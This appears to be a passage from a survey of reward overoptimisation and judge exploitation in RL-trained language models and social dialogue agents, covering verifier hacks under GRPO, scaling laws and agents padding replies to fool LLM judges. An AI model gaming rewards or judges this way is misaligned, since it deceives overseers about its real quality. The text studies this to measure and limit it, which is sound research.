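A policy that already exploits the error often can quickly learn to do so almost every time. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), 56.2% of the test responses that an automatic checker accepted were hacks before GRPO began. After training on only 320 sampled responses, 97.8% were. The checker's acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct responses fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The results changed in the same direction in all five repetitions.

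Selecting replies with a classifier, without training the chatbot further, can also bring out an unwanted trait in dialogue. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang et al., 2024) trained classifiers on conversations between users and the chatbot BlenderBot. The chatbot then wrote 20 candidate replies at each turn, and a classifier picked one. When the classifier picked the reply it rated most likely to get an answer, the share of controversial messages rose from 17% to 24.5% and the share of unfriendly ones from 9% to 12.5%. People liked these replies no better than the original chatbot's.

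When the classifier instead looked for replies likely to get a joyful answer of at least five words, only 8.5% of messages were controversial, and people preferred the new replies by 9.5 percentage points. Both signals were rough proxies for quality, but provoking people was an easy way to satisfy only the earlier one. Trained dialogue agents can also mislead language-model judges. In *SOTOPIA-π* (2024), GPT-4 overrated agents trained on its own scores.

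### The rise and fall of true reward

Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy can be optimised against an imperfect reward before its true quality starts to fall. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a *gold* reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller *proxy* models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of responses. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

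They measured how much the policy had changed by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = average of log(π(y) / π₀(y))

Here π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities that the optimised policy and the original one give to a response y, and the average covers responses from the optimised policy. The divergence is 0 if nothing has changed. For best-of-n selection it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.84 for 16 responses. Gao and colleagues use its square root, d, as their measure of distance. For the change in gold score, they found

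best-of-n selection: R = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. In both formulas, α sets the initial gain and β determines how soon errors outweigh it. The gain peaks where the slope is zero, at d = α/(2β) for selection and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. It falls back to zero at twice the peak distance for selection and about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning.

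The bicycle example follows nearly the same curve. It peaks at about 20 dialogues, so the selection formula predicts that the gain ends at roughly 9,700, and in the example it ends at about 7,500. The curves are similar because the judge's top score grows roughly in proportion to d, while the harm from warmth grows with d².

Gao and colleagues explain their constants similarly. In their account, random error reduces α because part of the selection is for noise. They attribute most of β to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on, where a feature such as length no longer indicates quality. Larger proxies had smaller values of β and higher peaks. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

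The researchers chose the formula for selection using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold very close to the starting point, because its slope would be infinite there. Values of d also aren't comparable between the two methods, since reinforcement learning changes a policy much more for the same gain.

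Later work supports the general pattern of a rise and then a fall in quality under other conditions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard, the formula from reinforcement learning fit the results with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. Liu and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall when the reward came from language-model judges that didn't reason before scoring. A penalty on KL divergence, a common safeguard, did not prevent it. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, such a penalty only had the same effect as stopping training earlier.

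Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the peak depends on the amount of training data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 responses per prompt. They derived that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K})

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K exceeds about log M, the proxy has no more useful information to give, and further optimisation risks exploiting its errors. In the experiments, the peak gain followed √(log M) closely as M rose from 600 to 300,000. With 500 times as much data, √(log M) grows by only 40%, so extra labels soon bring small returns. The theory treats selection as choosing among normally distributed qualities, as the best-of-n calculation does, and the law held although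 the actual gold scores were somewhat skewed.

A reward that works well for best-of-n selection can still be unsafe for reinforcement learning. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three types of reward model did about equally well at selection, but two of them soon led to reward hacking when used to train policies with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older alternative to GRPO.

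### When simulated raters reproduce the decline

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the same decline with three sources of preferences: crowd workers, a single GPT-4 prompt, and a pool of 13 simulated raters. The pool combined different models and prompts, and the researchers reversed a random 25% of its choices. Each source chose the better of two responses to each of 10,000 instructions. The researchers trained a reward model on each source's choices and optimised a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA policy against it.

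The policy's win rate rose and then fell when the crowd workers or the noisy pool judged the responses, but it didn't fall when the single GPT-4 prompt did. Rater variability was 0.35 for the crowd workers, 0.43 for the noisy pool and only 0.10 for GPT-4. Reversing choices at random seemed to be enough to produce some decline, although the decline was strongest when the researchers also used all 13 raters.

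The noise here affected the labels rather than the reward itself, so this result is consistent with the claim that random error only slows learning. A reward model trained on a limited number of noisy labels learns mistaken patterns and applies them the same way every time, so the policy can exploit them. Dubois and colleagues propose a similar explanation as a hypothesis. The same reasoning applies to dialogue agents trained on a reward model fitted to a judge's scores, as in SOTOPIA-RL.

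The same GPT-4 prompt supplied both the training preferences and the win rates, so any error that raised the reward could also have raised the win rate. The steady rise with GPT-4 therefore doesn't show that its preferences were safe to optimise. In a better test, human raters preferred the policy trained on GPT-4's choices to a fixed opponent 50% of the time, compared with 44% before training, 55% for the policy trained on human choices and 43% for the policy trained on the noisy pool's choices. Before the random reversals, the pool and the GPT-4 prompt had each agreed with people about 65% of the time, so GPT-4's consistency probably helped the policy trained on its choices.

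### Why the most accurate reward may teach slowly

Even a reward that ranks every response correctly can train a policy slowly if its scores hardly vary. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that, however accurate the reward is, the time needed to improve a policy by a given amount has a lower limit proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the average variance of the reward among responses to the same prompt. If V falls to an eighth of its value, this minimum time doubles.

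To test this, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on seven rewards. One was a high-quality reward model, which they treated as the ground truth. Another kept the ground truth's ranking but moved its scores closer together. The other five came from reward models trained on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and other responses. The table shows the two extremes of those five alongside the two accurate rewards.

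| Reward | Variance | Pairs of the policy's responses ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66% |
| Model trained only on other responses | 0.314 | 59% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% |
| Ground truth with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the squeezed reward improved true quality much more slowly than training on less accurate rewards. Early in training, one of the imperfect reward models worked better than the ground truth. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward correlated with the reward's variance at 0.83 and with its accuracy on the policy's responses at −0.28. The second correlation was negative partly because an accurate reward with low variance was deliberately included. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94, but these correlations cover only six rewards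 and exclude the ground truth.

Razin and colleagues still find that accuracy matters. When training on an imperfect reward continued long enough, true quality levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. In a second experiment with public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance raised its scores the most, but that model was too inaccurate to produce the best policies. For best-of-n selection, where only the ranking matters, a perfectly accurate reward is always the best choice.

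Their main experiments used a training method that, unlike GRPO, does not divide by the group's standard deviation. That division would undo a uniform compression of the scores if they were exact, but it would also magnify any noise in them. If the true differences among four bicycle episodes shrink to a tenth of a point while the judge's random error stays at half a point, the advantages will mostly reflect the error.

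## Dialogue agents trained on a judge's scores

To find out how a judge's errors affect a dialogue agent, researchers can have people and the judge score the same conversations before and after training. *SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison for a small model trained on dialogues selected using GPT-4's scores. People's scores for the model rose after training, but by much less than GPT-4's.

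### Learning from the dialogues GPT-4 scored highly

For each round of training, GPT-4 wrote 100 new scenarios, each with two characters who had private goals. Language models played every scenario ten times with different pairs of characters. GPT-4 then scored the dialogues on goal completion, the dimension on which its scores agree best with people's. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B to reproduce the turns in the high-scoring dialogues.

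Fine-tuning on dialogues that GPT-4 scored as good is gentler than GRPO because the model only imitates good dialogues and is never trained to avoid bad ones. GPT-4 also scores each batch before fine-tuning starts, so the model can't keep adjusting to the judge as it trains.

The dialogues came from two sources. In *behaviour cloning*, GPT-4 played both characters and Mistral learned from those dialogues. In *self-reinforcement*, Mistral played both characters and learned from the top fifth of its own dialogues in each scenario. The best agent was trained with cloning, then self-reinforcement.

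To test the agents, the researchers had each one talk to GPT-3.5 in SOTOPIA's 14 hardest scenarios. Two people rated each of 28 conversations per agent without knowing which model played which character. If the two raters' scores were far apart, the researchers collected new ones. The table shows the goal completion results.

| Agent | GPT-4's score | Human score | Excess | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
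| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.21 | 4.08 | 0.13 | not reported |
| Mistral-7B before training | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Self-reinforcement only | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Cloning only | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 | 0.73 |
| Cloning, then self-reinforcement | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 | 0.58 |

The best of the trained agents scored only 0.18 points below the GPT-4 agent when GPT-4 was the judge, but 0.96 points below it when people were. Its gain over the untrained model was 2.46 points in GPT-4's scores and 1.40 points in the human scores, or about 57% as much.

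These figures are rough because the sample is small. When GPT-4 scored 140 conversations in the same scenarios, the gain was only 1.50 points, from 3.84 to 5.34. The human-rated gain on goal completion narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), and the shortfall against the GPT-4 agent could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). The excess of GPT-4's scores over people's depends less on which conversations were sampled, since both scored the same ones, but the researchers did not test whether its growth could be due to chance. The drop in correlation from 0.76 to 0.58 could easily be due to chance.

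The human ratings also rose by 2.05 points for believability, 1.91 for relationship and 1.11 for social rules. All three gains were statistically significant, although the training had selected only for goal completion. Ratings for money and secrets hardly changed, and the knowledge rating fell by 0.14. Untrained Mistral's human rating for believability was only 5.25, which left plenty of room for improvement.

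GPT-4's excess on the overall score barely changed, from 0.84 before training to 0.85 after. The excess grew by 1.06 points on goal completion and 0.82 on knowledge, but shrank by 1.09 on believability and 0.83 on social rules. Comparing only the overall scores would miss the change on the dimension used for training.

Without using the rubric, the researchers also read nine conversations per agent in a scenario where the agent's character wants to injure someone, and counted how often the agent said it intended to do so. The untrained model said this in every conversation, and the best trained agent and GPT-4 each said it in 44%. This is only one scenario, but the result supports the human raters' view that training had helped somewhat.

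### Rewards for single utterances

Yu and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of filtering dialogues. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B to imitate GPT-4o's dialogues, then trained it with GRPO on a reward for each utterance that combined goal completion, relationship and knowledge. A model fitted to GPT-4o's labels produced the reward, and GPT-4o was also the main judge in the tests.

On the hard scenarios, the policy scored 6.76 for goal completion after imitation alone. Giving every utterance the whole episode's goal score as its reward lowered this to 5.61. Rewarding each utterance by a rating of its own contribution to the goal raised it to 7.21, and adding ratings for relationship and knowledge raised it to 7.81. The ratings helped only if GPT-4o had seen how the conversation ended. When it rated each utterance from the preceding turns alone, the trained policy scored 6.69, slightly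 below imitation alone.

Yu and colleagues then looked for signs of reward hacking by having four other models and a group of people score the agents.

| Who scored goal completion | Imitation only | Goal reward | Three-part reward | Gain from the two added dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.76 | 7.21 | 7.81 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 | 6.76 | 7.35 | 8.25 | 0.90 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.06 | 6.49 | 7.35 | 0.86 |
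| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.83 | 7.05 | 7.75 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.19 | 7.49 | 8.05 | 0.56 |
| People | not reported | 5.80 | 5.89 | 0.09 |

The paper concludes that no reward hacking occurred, because every judge and the human raters ranked the three-part reward first. The human ratings support that ranking but not the size of the gain. Adding the two dimensions raised scores by more than half a point with all five judges, but by only 0.09 with the human raters. The human raters did confirm the advantage of the goal reward over a policy trained by the SOTOPIA-π method, putting it at 0.39 points, close to GPT-4o's 0.37.

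Four human annotators from the researchers' circle rated only 28 conversations per method. GPT-4o's averages match those for the full set of 140, so some of the difference may come from which conversations people saw. The agreement of five judges is weaker evidence than it seems, because language models make many of the same errors.

Length may explain part of the disagreement. The average utterance grew from 37 words after imitation training to 52 with the goal reward and 77 with the three-part reward. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign of richer engagement, but longer replies did not help Wang and colleagues' agents negotiate better.

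The two added dimensions helped the agent cope with new partners. With DeepSeek-V3 as partner, the policy trained on the goal reward scored 5.57, the one trained by imitation 6.00, and the one trained on the three-part reward 6.38. The three-part policy beat imitation with all five partners tested, by margins ranging from 1.48 points with GPT-4o to only 0.17 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The reward did not cover keeping secrets, and the agent revealed more of them. Across all 90 scenarios, its average secrets score fell from −0.09 after imitation to −0.61, and to as low as −1.31 when the researchers weighted the three dimensions differently. Earning points for exchanging information and building closeness gives an agent a reason to confide. The overall score still rose from 3.55 to 3.94 because gains on other dimensions were larger.

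### A judge's score compared with real replies

Researchers can train a dialogue agent without a judge by using conversations people have already had. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) compared this approach with training on a judge's scores, using DailyDialog, a collection of short everyday conversations written by people. The model being trained, Qwen2.5-3B, read the start of a conversation and wrote the next turn.

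In the first approach, the judge, another copy of Qwen2.5-3B, compared the policy's reply with the real one. It scored how similar the two were in meaning and how much of the real reply's information the policy had included, for a maximum reward of 2. The researchers trained one policy that reasoned before replying and one that did not.

The second approach raised the probability that the policy gives to the real reply. Without reasoning, this is ordinary fine-tuning. With reasoning, the probability of a reply y in conversation x depends on which line of reasoning z the policy happens to produce, and averaging over all of them is impractical. The researchers therefore maximised a lower bound:

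log p(y|x) ≥ average over z of log p(y|x,z)

Suppose the policy is equally likely to produce two lines of reasoning, and the real reply has a probability of 0.1 after one and 0.2 after the other. The reply's overall probability is 0.15, and the logarithm of that is −1.90. The average of the two separate logarithms is slightly lower, at −1.96. Training reinforces the reasoning that led to 0.2 and makes the real reply more probable after either line of reasoning.

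Two people then compared 100 replies from each model with the real replies, without knowing which was which, and chose the more appropriate one in each pair. A 50% win rate would mean they had no overall preference for the real reply.

| Training | Judge's reward at the end | Log-probability of real replies | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's score, no reasoning | about 1.4 | −4.4 | 0% |
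| Judge's score, with reasoning | about 1.8 | −10.2 | 0% |
| Real replies, no reasoning | not reported | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Real replies, with reasoning | not reported | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The judge's reward rose throughout training, but the policies trained on it won no comparisons. Reasoning increased the reward but made real replies even less probable. Reasoning helped when the policy was trained on real replies.

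The policies learned to write very long replies, repeat what the other speaker had just said, ask needless questions and offer several alternative replies in parentheses. The researchers filtered out some of these tricks and added a reward for suitable length, but the policies found others. The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive to use in training.

The rubric partly caused the padding. A reply that contains everything the real speaker said, plus a great deal more, is complete, and neither of the two criteria penalizes the excess. Even a perfectly accurate judge would therefore have allowed some padding.

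The checks on the judge were also weaker than they appear. Gandhi and colleagues report that Claude's scores correlated with human ratings at above 0.5 on both criteria, and that Qwen's scores correlated with Claude's at above 0.5. They do not report how well Qwen's scores correlated with human ratings. If the two reported correlations were exactly 0.5, the third could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1.

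### Three training judges for emotional support

If judges differ in their errors, policies trained on different judges should turn out differently. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, tested this with agents that comfort a simulated user over as many as 30 turns. The user starts with unmet needs on three scales: to be understood, to be soothed and to be encouraged to act. After each reply, the judge estimates how far each need has changed. The reward is the resulting fall in the distance from a state where all needs are met:

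r = √(x² + y² + z²) before the reply − √(x² + y² + z²) after it

A user who lacks 3 points of understanding and 4 of comfort is at a distance of 5. A reply that provides one point of comfort leaves 3 and 3, a distance of 4.24, and earns 0.76.

The researchers combined this immediate reward with the rewards from later turns, so a reply could also get credit for progress it made possible. They trained four policies with each of three judges, then tested them on 30 cases with Gemini 2.5 Pro as both judge and simulated user. The table shows the test scores.

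| Policy | Before training | Trained with Qwen3-235B | Trained with MiniMax-M2.5 | Trained with GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 | 58.2 | 56.8 | 59.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 41.5 | 43.5 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.5 | 68.4 | 68.0 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.9 | 84.2 | 83.8 | 83.4 |

Changing the judge moved the score by at most 2.7 points, far less than changing the training method did. With the same judge, Qwen2.5-7B scored 28.2 when trained with ordinary GRPO on whole conversations and 58.2 when trained with MICA.

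MiniMax-M2.5 gave higher rewards than the other two judges throughout training, but the policies trained with it did no better or worse than the others. This is the expected result if its rewards were higher by a constant amount.

The researchers compared the judges directly by having all three and Gemini score the same replies. Each judge's three estimates for a reply form a vector, and the *cosine similarity* of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. The average similarity was between 0.78 and 0.88 for every pair of judges, so they mostly agreed on which needs a reply had met, though they disagreed about how much it had helped.

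That agreement is less impressive than a correlation of the same size. In the only conversation the paper prints in full, the judge scores 11 of the 12 replies as (1, 1, 1) and the other as (1, 3, 3). Those two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.93, so a judge that gave every reply (1, 1, 1) would appear to agree almost perfectly with the paper's judge without scoring the best reply above the others.

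The rescored replies also came from Gemini's conversations, not the trained policies, so the comparison can't show whether the judges still agreed after training. All three training judges are large models, and they used the same framework as the test. No people rated the results. Qwen2.5-7B improved by only 1.3 points on EQ-Bench, a separate test judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 42.5 points on the test that uses the training framework. The benchmarks measure somewhat different abilities, but a difference this large suggests that much of the improvement is specific to the framework.

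### How recent papers evaluate their agents

Li and colleagues used separate judges for training and testing in 2024, and most of the later papers do too.

| Paper | Source of the reward | Main test judge | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | GPT-4o's labels | GPT-4o | Goal scores for 28 conversations per method |
| Gandhi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | None | 100 comparisons per model |
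| Zhang, Sun and colleagues | Qwen3-235B, MiniMax-M2.5 or GLM-4.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | None |
| *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Best of three outputs in 50 situations |

One of these four papers uses the same judge for training rewards and for testing, and three include human ratings. Wang and colleagues (2025) also used different judges for training and testing. Five papers are too few to show what is typical.

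The human ratings measure different things. In the last paper in the table, the policy plans a strategy before each utterance, and its reward depends on how much the judge's goal scores vary among the candidate replies. If the scores vary a lot, the policy gets the goal score. If they are nearly equal, the difference may be noise, so the policy gets a score for following its strategy instead. The trained agent scored 7.65 on the hard scenarios, compared with 6.97 for GPT-4o. But the three linguistics students who rated its output compared it only with other versions of the same agent, so their ratings don't show whether it beats GPT-4o.

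Like Wang and colleagues, this paper justifies using GPT-4o as a test judge by citing results for the older GPT-4. One of the studies it cites, SOTOPIA-π, found the lowest correlation, 0.58, for its best trained agent, which is the kind of agent this paper evaluates.

Of the papers in the table, only Yu and colleagues' paper reports human and judge scores on the same scale, and it omits the human score for the policy before reinforcement learning. SOTOPIA-π, with 28 conversations per agent, is therefore still the best evidence on how much further a judge's scores rise above human scores when a social agent trains on them.

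### Exploitation or long-standing leniency

A growing excess may mean that the policy learned to exploit the judge. It may also mean that the judge always scored fluent, agreeable dialogue too high and training produced more of it. These explanations overlap, because a policy can exploit only a bias that the judge already has. The difference still matters, because a team can measure a long-standing bias on ordinary dialogues and allow for it, whereas an exploit may not appear in any dialogue from before training.

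Gandhi and colleagues' results are a clear case of exploitation. The replies became worse than the untrained model's and used tricks, such as listing alternatives in parentheses, that hardly ever appear in normal conversation.

In SOTOPIA-π, by contrast, human ratings rose along with the judge's. If the model had learned to exploit the judge, self-reinforcement would probably have added the most to the excess of GPT-4's scores over human ratings, because it selected most strictly on GPT-4's scores. It added only 0.28 points when used alone and 0.15 after cloning, whereas cloning, in which Mistral copied GPT-4's own dialogues, added 0.91.

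Fluency alone can't explain that increase. GPT-4 scored its own dialogues, GPT-3.5's and the trained agent's above 9 out of 10 for believability, but its excess on goal completion was only 0.64 for its own dialogues and 0.13 for GPT-3.5's. More likely, a 7-billion-parameter model learns GPT-4's conversational style more easily than its skill at achieving goals, and the judge gives credit for the style.

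The human ratings of the other character are consistent with this. When GPT-4 played against GPT-3.5, it scored 5.25 for goal completion and its partner scored 3.64. The best trained agent scored 4.29 and its partner 5.55. Wang, Yu and colleagues suggest that the trained agent reached more agreements that satisfied both sides. If so, those agreements tended to suit the partner better, as when a bicycle buyer pays $165 and parts on friendly terms. A judge that treats a friendly agreement as success would overrate that buyer, whether or not the buyer was a trained agent.

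Yu and colleagues' results also fit leniency better. GPT-4o's excess was larger for the three-part reward than for the goal reward (1.92 points compared with 1.41), but so was its correlation with human scores (0.87 compared with 0.75). A policy that had learned to fool the judge in some conversations would probably have lowered the correlation.

The amount of optimisation may explain much of the contrast between the studies. Mistral was trained on one or two batches of filtered dialogues, while Gandhi and colleagues' policies trained for about 800 steps against a judge no larger than themselves. A direct test, which none of these studies ran, would have people and the judge score both the trained agent's dialogues and dialogues from untrained models matched on length, warmth and how often they end in agreement. If the judge's scores exceeded people's by the same amount on both sets, the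 judge's leniency would explain the gap.

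## Training on GPT-3.5 scores and testing on GPT-4 scores

Li and colleagues trained a dialogue agent on GPT-3.5's scores and then tested it with GPT-4 as the judge. The agent's GPT-4 score rose slightly after training, but the experiment can't show how much quality was lost by using the cheaper judge.

### Steering a frozen model

Training the agents in the previous section changed the language model's own parameters. Li and colleagues instead left their language model, Llama-2-7B, unchanged and trained a much smaller model, the *planner*, to steer it. Their method, Dialogue Action Tokens, treats each utterance as a move in a game.

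On the agent's turn, the planner reads the conversation so far and produces 64 numbers, which are its *action*. The method expands these into two *prefix tokens* and puts them in front of Llama's input text. Llama represents every token as 4,096 numbers, so a prefix token can have values that match no real word. Llama then writes the utterance and the partner replies. In the bicycle negotiation, one action might make the buyer firmer and another warmer, but nobody assigns these meanings in advance.

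GPT-3.5 scored the three-round dialogues on SOTOPIA's seven dimensions, and the average score was the reward. Li and colleagues used GPT-3.5 "to lower the cost of RL [reinforcement learning] training".

### What the cheaper judge saved

Training used 10,000 episodes of three steps each. GPT-3.5 was therefore called 30,000 times if it scored the dialogue after every step, or 10,000 times if it scored only the finished dialogues. The table is based on assumed lengths of 2,000 tokens for the instructions and dialogue in each call and 700 tokens for the judge's output, or about 50 for each of its fourteen scores. The prices come from OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) and from its model pages, *GPT-4* and *GPT-4 Turbo*.

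| Judge | Input price per million tokens | Output price per million tokens | 10,000 calls | 30,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | $0.50 | $1.50 | $21 | $62 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | $10 | $30 | $410 | $1,230 |
| GPT-4 | $30 | $60 | $1,020 | $3,060 |

The totals depend on the assumed token counts, but the ratios barely do. GPT-4 Turbo cost 20 times as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo for any mix of input and output, and GPT-4 cost 40 to 60 times as much. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo had widened. An older OpenAI price list, *Language models*, has the same price for GPT-4 but lists GPT-3.5 Turbo at $2 per million tokens.

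Even GPT-4 was far cheaper than human judges, who would have cost $41,000 to $62,000 for 10,000 conversations at SOTOPIA's rates. Li and colleagues trained on a fixed set of dialogues, so they could have reused the scores for any number of planners. A cheaper judge would save more in GRPO training, where every run produces new dialogues that need new scores.

The choice of cheap judge changed in July 2024, when OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo* page began recommending GPT-4o mini instead, as a cheaper and more capable model.

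### How certain the gain is

With Llama-2 as the partner and GPT-4 as the judge, the agent averaged 3.24 before training and 3.59 after. GPT-4 averaged 3.53 when it played the agent's part. Each average has a 68% confidence interval of about ±0.14, which is one standard error. If the samples are independent, the standard error of the difference between two averages is

√(0.14² + 0.14²) ≈ 0.20

| Comparison | Difference | Standard errors | 95% interval |
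|---|---|---|---|
| Trained agent and untrained agent | 0.35 | 1.8 | −0.04 to 0.74 |
| Trained agent and GPT-4 | 0.06 | 0.3 | −0.33 to 0.45 |

If training had no effect, a difference of at least 0.35 in either direction would occur about 8% of the time. The gain is therefore suggestive but just misses the usual 5% threshold. The lead over GPT-4 could easily be due to chance, and confirming a true lead of 0.06 would take about 40 times as many dialogues.

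The samples may not be independent. If the agents played the same scenarios, their scores were probably correlated, because some scenarios are harder than others. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference would fall to 0.14. The gain would then be 2.5 standard errors, which is statistically significant, but the lead over GPT-4 would still be only 0.4 standard errors.

Li and colleagues also tested the agent with Llama-3 as its partner. If the intervals in that test are about as wide and the samples are independent, a difference between two agents must again exceed about 0.39 points to be significant.

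GPT-4's leniency as a judge is another reason to doubt the lead. In SOTOPIA, it inflated Llama-2-70b-chat's scores by about half a point more than it inflated GPT-4's. If it inflated the smaller Llama-2 model's scores by a similar margin here, human raters would have put the trained agent about half a point below GPT-4. The comparison with the untrained agent is safer because Llama-2 wrote the utterances in both cases, so much of the leniency should cancel out. In SOTOPIA-π, GPT-4's overall scores exceeded the human raters' by almost the same amount before and after training.

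An overall gain of 0.35 amounts to 2.45 points across seven dimensions. It could come from better bargaining, a warmer manner that improves the relationship score, or both.

### What the held-out judge can show

The planner's training reward came from GPT-3.5, not GPT-4, so a fault found only in GPT-3.5 can't explain a gain in GPT-4's scores. In Zheng and colleagues' test, for example, GPT-3.5 preferred answers padded with repeated material far more often than GPT-4 did. If the planner had merely learned to make Llama pad its replies this way, GPT-4's scores would probably have risen little.

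The experiment doesn't include a planner trained on GPT-4's scores, so we can't tell whether GPT-3.5 was good enough or whether GPT-4's rewards would have produced a much larger gain. By the estimate above, having GPT-4 score the same training dialogues would have cost roughly $1,000 to $3,000. Later experiments test this directly by changing only the training judge.

Li and colleagues also don't report GPT-3.5's scores for the trained agent. If those scores rose by about 0.35, as GPT-4's did, the full improvement carried over to GPT-4. If they rose by a whole point, about two thirds of the improvement appeared only in GPT-3.5's scores. That would suggest reward hacking, even though GPT-4's scores also rose.

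A third gap is how closely the two judges agree on these dialogues. Having GPT-4 score 300 of the training dialogues would have cost about $31 and shown how often GPT-3.5 gave the higher score to the worse of two attempts at the same scenario. This matters because no one has published figures on how well GPT-3.5's scores on SOTOPIA's rubric match human ratings.

The last gap is human ratings of the agent, though some later work on trained dialogue agents does include human judgments. *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive* (2025) reports that three experts rated a persuasion agent 3.43 out of 5 before training and 4.63 after. It also compares the trained agent with an existing system on 9,653 real customer conversations. *DVPO* (2025) compares GPT-4o's goal-completion scores with those of professional annotators on 1,110 samples. The averages differed by 0.021 on a five-point scale, so GPT-4o was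 not much more lenient than the annotators overall, but the two could still rank the dialogues differently.

Most of these gaps are now difficult to fill with the original judges. OpenAI planned to shut down the remaining versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on 23 October 2026, according to a *Deprecation notice* copied to its developer forum. By mid-November, OpenAI no longer listed them among the models awaiting shutdown. People could still rate the dialogues if Li and colleagues kept the transcripts.

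### Why there was little room for reward hacking

Li and colleagues say their design avoids the damage that optimising a reward can do to a model's language. Judging from how the method works, it probably limits reward hacking in other ways too, but the experiment didn't test this.

In GRPO training, if the judge overrates a closing line, the model uses that line more often and the judge overrates it again. Li and colleagues' planner instead made a single pass through a fixed buffer of scored dialogues. If GPT-3.5 overrated 100 of the 10,000 dialogues, the planner could learn from those 100, but it couldn't produce thousands more for GPT-3.5 to overrate.

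The planner also had limited control over the wording, because it sent a frozen Llama only 64 numbers per utterance. Gandhi and colleagues' policies, which could change the language model itself, learned to list alternative replies in parentheses. That behavior would probably be harder to produce with the planner, but the planner could still make Llama do more of what it already does. For example, 64 numbers are enough to make every reply warmer, and excessive warmth may be enough to mislead a judge.

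The risk of a fixed buffer is that the planner may choose actions unlike any in it, for which its reward estimates are unreliable. If an estimate is too high, the agent will do worse than predicted, and no new scores will correct the error during training.

The same restrictions limit how far the agent can improve, so they may partly explain the small gain. They also make the result weak evidence of how safe GPT-3.5's scores would be as a reward in a long GRPO run, where the policy has far more opportunity to find the judge's errors.

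### Two judges from one company

GPT-4 is useful for catching faults in GPT-3.5's scoring that it doesn't share. But in the Chatbot Arena comparisons, the two models contradicted the same human votes far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. If both overrate a buyer who pays $165 and parts on friendly terms, training on GPT-3.5's scores will raise GPT-4's scores without producing a better negotiator.

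Kim and colleagues found that sharing a developer raised models' agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points in the larger of the two multiple-choice datasets they analysed, and by 2 in the smaller.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, a task closer to judging dialogue. They subtracted the human ratings from each model's ratings to get its errors, then measured how strongly the errors of each pair of models correlated. For models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65. It was only 0.02 higher for models from the same company, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the correlation comes from mistakes in the human ratings, which affect both models' errors in the same way. Even so, the result suggests that a held-out judge from another company would have been only a slightly better check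 than GPT-4.

A more expensive model from the same company may not help much either, because the more expensive models Rao and Callison-Burch tested made the same errors as the cheaper ones.

### PPDPP, which used GPT-3.5 for both jobs

In *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a similar planner, PPDPP. They used the same judge for training and testing, but compared its judgments with people's.

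| | Dialogue Action Tokens | PPDPP |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's choice at each turn | 64 numbers | One of 5 to 11 named strategies |
| Training dialogues | Fixed set of 10,000 | 1,000 new ones, produced during training |
| Training judge | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Test judge | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
| Judge compared with people | No | On 50 dialogues per task |
| People compared the agents | No | On 100 dialogues |

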